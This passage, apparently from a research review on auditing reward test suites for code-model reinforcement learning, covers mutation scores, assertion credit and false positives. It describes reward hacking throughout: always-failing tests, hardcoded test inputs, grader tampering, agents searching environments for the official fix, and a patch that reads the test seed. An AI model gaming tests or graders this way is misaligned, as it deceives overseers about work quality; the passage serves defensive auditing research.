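$$\tilde c_i = \sum_{m \text{ detected by } i} \frac{\omega_m}{\kappa_m}.$$

Here $\omega_m$ is the candidate's weight and $\kappa_m$ is the number of assertions that detect it. An assertion's credit is its share of the total. This credit applies only if the attempt has a positive advantage and either the patch is correct or the test detects every candidate in $S$.

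The table applies the three methods to the leap-year tests, in the order shown. Every mutant has a weight of 1, and the last column treats each test as an assertion.

| Test | New kills | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto's adjustment | Share of assertion credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A, F, H | paid for 3 kills | +0.09 | 33% |
| 2024 | none | −0.61 | −0.09 | 8% |
| 1900 | C | paid for 1 kill | −0.03 | 25% |
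| 2000 | B, D | paid for 2 kills | +0.03 | 33% |

MIST-RL and Ockhamareto both discourage the 2024 test, although it is the only test that rejects `y%400==0`. Ockhamareto also gives the 1900 test a negative adjustment because it kills just one new mutant, even though no other test catches the plausible every-fourth-year rule. Sharing the credit for H between the 2023 and 2024 tests avoids discouraging the 2024 test, and the result doesn't depend on the order of the tests.

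MIST-RL and Ockhamareto favour short suites partly because redundant tests take time to run, and Huang and colleagues add that people must review and maintain them. Fewer people read a reward suite, and an apparently redundant test may catch a mistake that no mutant represents. An auditor who reuses these methods should probably push less hard for short suites.

### Do the trained models write better tests?

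Training with MIST-RL raised the share of mutants that CodeRM-8B's tests killed on HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval, from 45.5% to 74.0%. It also reduced the number of tests per task from 7.6 to 6.1. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded repeated kills as well as new ones, the kill rate was only 65.1%. Without the penalty for redundant tests, the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

The 28.5-point gain in mutation score brought a much smaller gain when the tests had to identify correct programs. Zhu and colleagues used the tests to choose among ten model-written programs for each HumanEval+ task. MIST-RL's tests led to a correct choice for 48.8% of tasks, compared with 45.7% for CodeRM-8B's. That is a difference of five tasks out of 164, and it fell to two with 20 candidates.

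Huang and colleagues applied MIST-RL's method to the same small model (Qwen3.5-4B) that they used for Ockhamareto, so the comparison is fair. The table counts at most the first five tests in each suite. A test is valid if it passes on the reference solution.

| Benchmark | Kills before training | Kills, MIST-RL | Kills, Ockhamareto | Valid tests, MIST-RL | Valid tests, Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
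| ULT (library functions) | 14.5% | 31.3% | 49.9% | 72.7% | 68.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 69.1% | 74.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| MBPP+ | 58.5% | 64.0% | 67.8% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| CodeContests | 11.6% | 32.4% | 44.6% | 64.1% | 61.5% |
| TestGenEval-Lite (repositories) | 16.6% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 57.6% |

Ockhamareto killed more mutants on every benchmark, with about three tests per task instead of nearly five. The CodeContests result is the most relevant for a reward suite, because wrong submissions by human contestants serve as the mutants. However, the five-test limit favours Ockhamareto, because the other models usually wrote 12 to 16 tests on ULT and the comparison excludes most of them.

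The extra kills came with many invalid tests. On ULT, 31% of Ockhamareto's tests failed on the reference. With a larger model (27 billion parameters), it killed more mutants, but 40% of its tests failed. Removing the credit for individual tests raised the share of valid tests from 68.8% to 77.1% but lowered the mutation score from 49.9% to 41.2%. An auditor can easily discard tests that fail on the reference, but tests that pass on it and reject other correct programs are harder to find. Neither project measured how common those tests are.

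Mohsin and colleagues measured this on a fixed collection of correct and incorrect repairs for 270 issues held out of training. The model's precision, the share of accepted repairs that were correct, rose from 26.8% to 41.7% after reinforcement learning. The model rejected more of the incorrect repairs (87.4%, up from 73.0%) and accepted more of the correct ones (80.0%, up from 72.0%). Precision probably stayed low because correct repairs were rare. If all these figures come from the same collection, only about one repair in nine was correct.

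Their ablations, which change one part of the training at a time, show what contributed to the higher precision.

| Training | Precision |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.8% |
| Reward only for correct patches | 28.5% |
| Full method without planted faults | 29.5% |
| Assertion credit assigned at random | 31.5% |
| Crashes also count as detections | 33.0% |
| Fixed operators only, no model-written variants | 35.0% |
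| Equal credit for every assertion | 38.0% |
| Score for the test, but no assertion credit | 38.4% |
| Full method | 41.7% |

Rewarding the test as a whole produced most of the improvement, raising precision from 28.5% to 38.4%. Assertion credit added another 3.3 points, but only when it went to the assertions that had detected something. Assigning it at random made the results worse.

The trained model's tests were still best at catching the kinds of faults it had trained on. They rejected 91% of variants made with familiar operators, 84% of those made with unfamiliar ones, 79% of those written by a model not used in training, and 74% of other systems' failed attempts to fix the issue. A mutation score based on the training operators would therefore have overstated how well the tests catch natural mistakes.

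Training on fixed operators alone made this problem worse. The tests detected every variant for all of the training issues, but only 66% of a fresh set of variants. When training included variants written by Claude Opus 4.8, the tests detected every variant for 88% of the training issues and caught 85% of the fresh set. An auditor should therefore judge a trained test writer on faults from a source that was not used in its reward.

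### How a test writer can game the reward

A model rewarded for killing mutants may kill them without writing useful tests. It can rely on mutants that crash, write tests that reject everything, or check incidental details of the reference solution. The table shows which part of each reward discourages each trick.

| Trick | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto | Mohsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on crashes | Only a small bonus for strict assertions | No term | Only failed assertions count as detections |
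| Rejecting everything | $R_{\text{fail}}$, and no credit for kills | The 0.2 term for valid tests, and a penalty for each invalid one | The −0.25 penalty in $h$ |
| Copying details of the reference | No term | No term | The official tests decide which candidates count |

A test that calls a function without checking its result can kill any mutant that crashes. These kills are genuine, since the mutant is wrong, but if a model can get enough reward from them, it has less incentive to write assertions. When Mohsin and colleagues counted crashes as detections, precision fell by 8.7 points, and the share of issues the model solved on its first attempt fell from 43.0% to 39.6%.

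MIST-RL has the clearest protection against tests that reject everything, because a test must pass on the reference before its kills count. The size of the penalty for failing that check still matters. The *MIST-RL* paper gives two sets of values, $R_{\text{fail}} = -1$ with $\beta = 3$ and $R_{\text{fail}} = -10$ with $\beta = 1$. Under the first set, a model that expects a valid test to make one new kill gains on average by guessing if the test has more than a 25% chance of being valid. Under the second, that threshold rises to about 90%.

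Ockhamareto's protection depends on whether the mutation score includes kills by tests that fail on the reference, which Huang and colleagues don't specify. If these kills count, a suite that always fails scores 0.8, while a valid suite that kills half of the mutants scores 0.6. The penalty for individual tests wouldn't help, because subtracting the average cancels it when every test fails. The software probably excludes such kills, since training raised the share of valid tests on ULT from 27.6% to 68.8%.

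The penalty that Mohsin and colleagues use is too small on its own to deter tests that always fail. If the patch is correct, a test with an assertion that always fails still "detects" every wrong candidate, so $V = 1 + 0.5 - 0.25 = 1.25$. A careful test that accepts the patch and detects seven of eight candidates scores 0.875. If the patch is wrong, the test that always fails receives the maximum of 1.5. The trained model evidently didn't adopt this strategy, because it accepted more correct repairs after training than before. But the formula still rewards the strategy, so longer training might lead the model to adopt it.

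A related experiment shows that a model can learn to reject correct programs even when it gets no reward for doing so. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained two code models to judge Python functions from MBPP, half of them correct and half of them mutants. A model received a reward of $b$ for answering "correct", whether or not it was right, and $r$ for answering "buggy" with an input that exposed a bug. Let $p$ be the share of the inputs given with "buggy" answers that exposed a bug before training. When $pr/b$ was 2, the models recognized correct functions about as often as before training. When it was 3, they recognized only 45% and 52% of them, because the large rewards for finding bugs had made the models more likely to answer "buggy" on every function.

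Copying details of the reference solution is the hardest trick to prevent. The model sees the reference solution in both MIST-RL and Ockhamareto. One of MIST-RL's mutation operators replaces a piece of text with an empty string or with the word "MUTATED". If the reference raises an error with the message "n must be positive", a test that requires this exact message kills both mutants and earns reward, even though it is over-strict.

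The reference solution can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 original solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999 because of missing brackets. That faulty solution passes a test with this date only if the test requires the wrong answer.

Mohsin and colleagues' method avoids some of these problems because it counts a variant with a reworded message only if the official tests reject it. The trained model's tests still rejected 22% of correct alternative repairs. In a further experiment, an assertion also lost credit if it rejected a correct alternative. This reduced the figure to 16% and slightly increased the share of wrong repairs rejected.

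Relying on the official tests also has the same drawback for an auditor as it does in SWE-Mutation, because the model gets no reward for catching a wrong patch that those tests accept.

A stricter rule would reward kills only if the reference and several independently written correct programs all pass the test. A test that always fails would then get no reward, and a test that checks for an exact error message would get one only if all of these programs happened to use that message. However, a weak model might write so few acceptable tests that every attempt in a group gets zero reward, and the model would then learn nothing from that task under GRPO.

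## Does a high mutation score protect a reward during training?

The leap-year suite {2024, 2023, 1900, 2000} kills all of the original eight mutants except the two equivalent ones, so its mutation score is 100%. It also accepts this program:

`y in (2000, 2024)`

The program returns true for the two leap years in the suite and false for every other year. It gets 95 of the 97 leap years between 1900 and 2299 wrong, yet it earns the same reward as the reference solution. No ordinary mutation operator would produce it, because it isn't a small change to a correct leap-year rule.

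### How far a perfect score extends

If a suite kills all of $M$ randomly drawn non-equivalent mutants, then by the limit given earlier for samples of wrong submissions, at most $1-0.05^{1/M}$ of all such mutants would survive, at 95% confidence. That is about 3% for 100 mutants and 0.1% for 3,000. A policy's wrong programs come from a different source than the mutants, so the limit does not apply to them.

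Even a very low survival rate gives little protection over a long training run. If the suite accepts 0.1% of the policy's wrong programs, the chance that at least one of $N$ wrong attempts earns reward is $1-0.999^N$, which reaches 95% at 3,000 attempts. If a policy writes 16 programs for each of 10,000 tasks and half of the programs are wrong, it makes 80,000 wrong attempts in one pass, and about 80 of them earn reward.

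GRPO then reinforces those programs. If $k$ of the $G$ programs in a group pass, each of the $k$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. A wrong program that passes gets +1 if half of its group passes, and +3.87 if it is the only one of 16 to pass. GRPO therefore reinforces wrong programs most strongly on the tasks that the policy otherwise fails. Training also makes similar programs more likely, and if the suite accepts those too, the survival rate rises while the mutation score stays the same.

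Gupta and Joshi describe such a shift for a language-model checker that has no reference answers. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. They add that nobody has directly measured whether audits done before training understate the errors a policy will exploit.

### Near misses, special cases and tampering

Wrong programs can earn reward in three quite different ways, and mutants represent only one of them well.

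| Type | Example | Do mutants of the reference represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Treating every fourth year as a leap year | Often |
| Special case | `y in (2000, 2024)` | Rarely |
| Tampering | Interfering with the process that runs the tests or records the result | Never |

A special case recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Rajan found a patch for the astronomy library astropy that supplies the right documentation text only for a property named `bar`, the name used in the test. Another patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

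If a function always gives the same output for the same input, a lookup table of test inputs and expected outputs can pass any fixed suite. Adding tests makes the table longer and harder to guess, but a table can still pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes checking a reward before training with deliberately bad submissions, including programs that hardcode the visible tests, loop forever or fail on hidden edge cases. An auditor can run such programs alongside the mutants, which at least shows how short a passing table can be.

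Tampering bypasses the tests, so killing more mutants does not protect against it. The remedy is to isolate the grading process from anything the submitted program can change.

The same is true of shortcuts to the answer. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on repository tasks whose environments still contained the official fix. The share of attempts that searched for this kind of material rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Better tests could not have stopped this, because the official fix passes every correct test. Liu and colleagues instead removed the material from the environment.

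### Random errors and persistent errors

Some research suggests that reinforcement learning tolerates a faulty reward surprisingly well. Most of it studies random errors, where the checker gives the wrong verdict by chance and may judge the same program differently next time. A wrong program then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

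As long as $J$ is positive, correct programs receive more reward on average than incorrect ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of training, such errors mainly slow learning when $J$ is positive, but the policy gets worse when $J$ is negative.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP while randomly reversing the test results for whole groups of programs. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score on validation tasks stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached without errors. The true loss could be larger, since the 95% interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They redrew the errors each time a task came up again, and state that the experiment doesn't model persistent blind spots.

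Most of a test suite's mistakes recur every time it grades the same program. A suite that accepts 1% of wrong programs and rejects no correct ones has a high $J$, 0.99. But a wrong program that it accepts, such as `y in (2000, 2024)`, earns 1 every time, so a policy that finds this program can't earn more by switching to a correct one.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted persistent errors in an arithmetic checker. One version accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model solved 85.6% of problems when trained with an error-free checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model trained with "Certainly" mostly added the word to its normal working, while the one trained with "python" learned to write code and make up the output.

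The outcome depended on how often the model used the word before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average, not simply on the error rate. A checker that accepted answers within a certain distance on either side of the correct one did less damage than a checker that accepted them on only one side, although the one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start. Like the error rate, a mutation score is an average measured before training, so it could mislead in the same way. However, these were artificial errors on arithmetic problems, and a code-writing policy may never find the gaps in a real suite.

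### What gets past real tests

In the November 2026 revision of Rajan's audit, the attack rate on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 22.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 57.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. For each task, the attacking model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' patch, and proposed up to three patches. If a patch passed, Rajan ran both it and the developers' patch on 6 to 12 more inputs and counted it only if the results differed.

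This check removed three tasks from Sonnet 4's total because their passing patches were the correct fix. Sonnet 5.5's rate is the average of three runs, which succeeded in 28, 29 and 28 tasks. Across all three runs, it succeeded in 35 different tasks. Both attackers faced the same tests, so any mutation score for those tests would have been the same for both.

These rates need some care, because a patch can behave differently from the developers' patch and still be acceptable. If we count only differences on inputs that the issue mentions, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. Sonnet 5.5 also saw an excerpt from the developers' patch, which a policy wouldn't have. Without the excerpt, its rate was 32.0%.

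Rajan then examined patches from models that had no instruction to cheat. The makers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model, had fine-tuned it on 5,016 attempts that passed their tasks' tests. The tests therefore determined which attempts the model learned from, as they do in reinforcement learning, although this was not reinforcement learning. Of 873 patches that Rajan compared with the official fixes, 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the issue. No person labelled these cases, but a language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. The estimate ranges from 6.4%, counting only patches that two model reviews both called wrong, to 10.5%, counting patches that either review called wrong.

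One of the wrong fixes removed the security checks from a login service. The same procedure found that 5.4% of the fixes were wrong in a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a third, Open-SWE-Traces.

An attack rate is the share of tasks where at least one wrong patch can pass, while a training-data rate is the share of accepted patches that are wrong. Rajan measured both on the benchmark DeepSWE. Attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%), but only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models (0.9%) were judged wrong. Wrong patches seem to get through gaps in the tests much less often in ordinary attempts than they can under attack, though training on the same tests could narrow the difference.

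The repair experiment gives reason to doubt claims that a gap has been closed. Many of the repair tests failed on the reference, and Rajan found that a model acting as judge was often wrong about the rest. In one run, the judge counted 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks as repaired by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later version of the procedure required every new test to pass on the reference and fail on the wrong patch. It produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM's data.

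Mutation testing also revealed gaps that attackers missed. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, graders check data instead of code. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 tasks and corrupted them in 780 ways, for example by scaling numbers, shuffling rows or inserting missing values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong data. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the minimum values were missing.

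None of the single-attempt attacks had beaten these five graders. A stronger attacker, with up to an hour per task, also failed on the four it finished. Rajan's explanation is that attackers look for shortcuts, whereas mutation finds loose tolerances and values that a grader never reads. This is good evidence for using both attacks and mutation, even though the mutants here were altered outputs rather than altered programs.

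### Training on weak and strong suites

Wrong programs that earn reward may not harm the trained model. In July 2026, Zhang tested whether they do by training the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 MBPP tasks with two rewards, one based on the original tests and the other on only the extra tests from MBPP+. Each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds, and Zhang specified the main analyses in advance.

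Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra tests. This share predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

The weak suite made training look more successful than it was. The model trained on it received 8.37 points more reward than the model trained on the extra tests. When both models were scored with the extra tests on 292 tasks held out of training, the model trained on the weak suite did only 0.20 points worse, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap.

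About 15% of the programs that the weak suite rewarded failed the extra tests, and a detailed audit found that 47.6% of those were wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. Roughly 7% of the rewarded programs were therefore wrong, and this caused little measurable harm.

A likely reason is that the mistakes had little in common. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, and Zhang found no sign of special-casing. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. When a wrong program and a correct one both pass, GRPO also gives them the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. The exception is a group in which every passing program is wrong. Such groups made up about 12% of the groups with any passing program, but their share didn't grow during training.

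The results are reassuring only for similar conditions. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. The held-out scores also rose by less than 3 points in total, which left little room for a difference between the two suites. Zhang continued with the other two models for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives. However, the test for one of them would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

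In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues first checked 17,861 repository tasks by having a language model write plausible wrong patches from the issue and running them through the training reward. On 5,351 tasks, nearly a third, at least one wrong patch earned full reward. In a task from the image library Pillow, the deciding test called the image-inversion function but didn't check its result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

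They then had a model strengthen the weak suites and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones, changing nothing else. The model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified at step 200, while the one trained with the original tests never got above 55.5% through step 350.

The model trained with the original tests appeared to master more tasks during training but did worse on new ones. Liu and colleagues removed a task from training once all eight attempts in a group passed. By step 250, they had removed 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests but only 29.0% with the stronger ones. The model had probably not mastered some of the tasks removed under the original tests.

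The gain of at least 3.6 points is larger than most gains on contest problems, but most comparisons in the paper used a single training run, so chance could account for part of it. Every task in the experiment also had a known gap, which makes it a favourable test of strengthening. This may be one reason the experiment showed a benefit and Zhang's did not, along with its larger model and longer tasks. In both experiments, reward on the training tasks was a poor measure of progress when the tests were weak.

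### A useful floor or false comfort

Neither experiment varied the mutation score itself, and no published study appears to have done so. A direct test would need several suites for the same tasks that accept the same share of correct programs but have different mutation scores, perhaps 50%, 70% and 90%. Researchers would train a model on each suite with several random seeds and compare the results on independent tests. So far, only indirect evidence supports the claim that a higher mutation score produces a better policy.

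The best argument for the score is that it sets a minimum standard. A surviving mutant that isn't equivalent or permitted is a specific wrong program that would earn full reward, and the auditor finds it before paying for training. The Pillow test would fail such an audit, because any mutant of the function that doesn't crash survives. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) uses mutation to set a minimum standard for training tasks for models that operate a computer. It planted errors in the runs of 417 candidate tasks and kept the 327 whose checks did well enough.

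The case against the score is that someone who sees 100% may stop looking for gaps in the tests. The leap-year suite reached 100% and still accepts a table of two years as a solution. Tests aimed at one source of faults also tend to do less well on faults from other sources, as Mohsin and colleagues found for a model trained to write tests.

These two views are mostly compatible. A low score is strong evidence that a suite needs work, as long as the surviving mutants reveal real gaps, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the suite is safe, and that evidence weakens the longer a policy trains against the suite. It makes sense to reject or repair tasks below a minimum score, but tasks above it still need checks that don't depend on mutants.

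### Fresh samples from the policy

Sampling programs from the policy most directly addresses the difference between mutants and real attempts. In Zhang's audit, just 16 samples per task were enough to locate much of the problem. About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 tasks, so repairing a few suites could remove a large share of them.

A small sample still misses many false positives. The programs written during training revealed false positives in 74 tasks where the first audit had found none. Those tasks had a median of only 14 passing samples, and finding no false positives among 14 is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 19%. Fresh samples also can't reveal a strategy until the policy has started using it, by which time training may already have reinforced it.

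Someone must also decide which passing programs are wrong. *TestJack* (2026), a method for checking programs that have passed a benchmark, recommends mutating the model's code. If a mutant survives, the tests don't fully check the part that was changed, so the auditor should examine that part first. This works well for programs that are nearly correct but can fail for those that hard-code the tested inputs. For example, changing either year in `y in (2000, 2024)` makes a test fail, so the tests kill all the obvious mutants and the program doesn't look suspicious.

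### Attackers that adapt

An attacking model can find special cases before the policy does. It also tests repairs properly, because it can try a different trick against the new tests. Rajan cites a project that alternated between attacking and repairing the graders of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. This cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

The remaining 12.1% is too high to ignore, and a failed attack is only weak evidence that a stronger model would also fail. After engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro, Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. An auditor should use an attacker at least as capable as the policy is likely to become, run it several times, and name the attacker when reporting the result.

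Attackers can also waste effort on tricks that no policy would produce. It seems reasonable to fix the tests against the simplest tricks first, since a policy is more likely to produce those by accident.

### Randomized and withheld tests

A table of answers can pass any fixed suite but fails when the inputs keep changing. For example, each reward calculation could add ten random years between 1900 and 2299 to the four leap-year tests.

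| Wrong program | The four fixed tests | Chance that ten random years catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Every fourth year, `y%4==0` | reject it | 7% |
| Two memorized years, `y in (2000, 2024)` | accept it | 93% |

The random years almost always catch the memorized answers but usually miss the nearly correct solution, which the fixed test with 1900 catches every time. Random inputs therefore work best when added to tests that kill mutants.

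*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) supports this with an experiment on logic puzzles. The task was to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the verifier checked only whether each train had the right label. Models trained on this reward learned to list the labels one by one. When the verifier also tested each answer on a disguised version of the puzzle with the same logical structure, training no longer produced the shortcut.

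The test inputs have to be unpredictable. One wrong fix in Rajan's training-data audit detected the fixed seed of the tests' random number generator and returned stored answers. All the programs in a GRPO group should also run on the same inputs, or some will have an advantage because their inputs are easier.

Choosing a random subset of existing tests is not enough because, under an all-or-nothing reward, the subset accepts every program that the full suite accepts, and sometimes others. Testing on new inputs requires a generator that produces only valid inputs and a way to judge the results. This is practical for many short functions but difficult for most repository issues.

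For those tasks, the auditor can withhold some tests from the reward and use them only to monitor training. If reward keeps rising while the pass rate on the withheld tests stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the suite. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows this pattern in a medical task where the reward was based on a list of written criteria. A separate measure of quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score on the training criteria kept rising to 72%.

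Withheld tests should come from a different source than the reward suite, since tests written to kill the same mutants could miss the same faults. Once the auditor moves a withheld test into the reward suite, that test no longer gives an independent measurement and needs a replacement.

A slower but more accurate set of tests can also provide the reward on some training steps. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues used an error-free checker on one step in ten, which was mostly enough to keep training from plateauing. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker but learned to combine it with correct answers.
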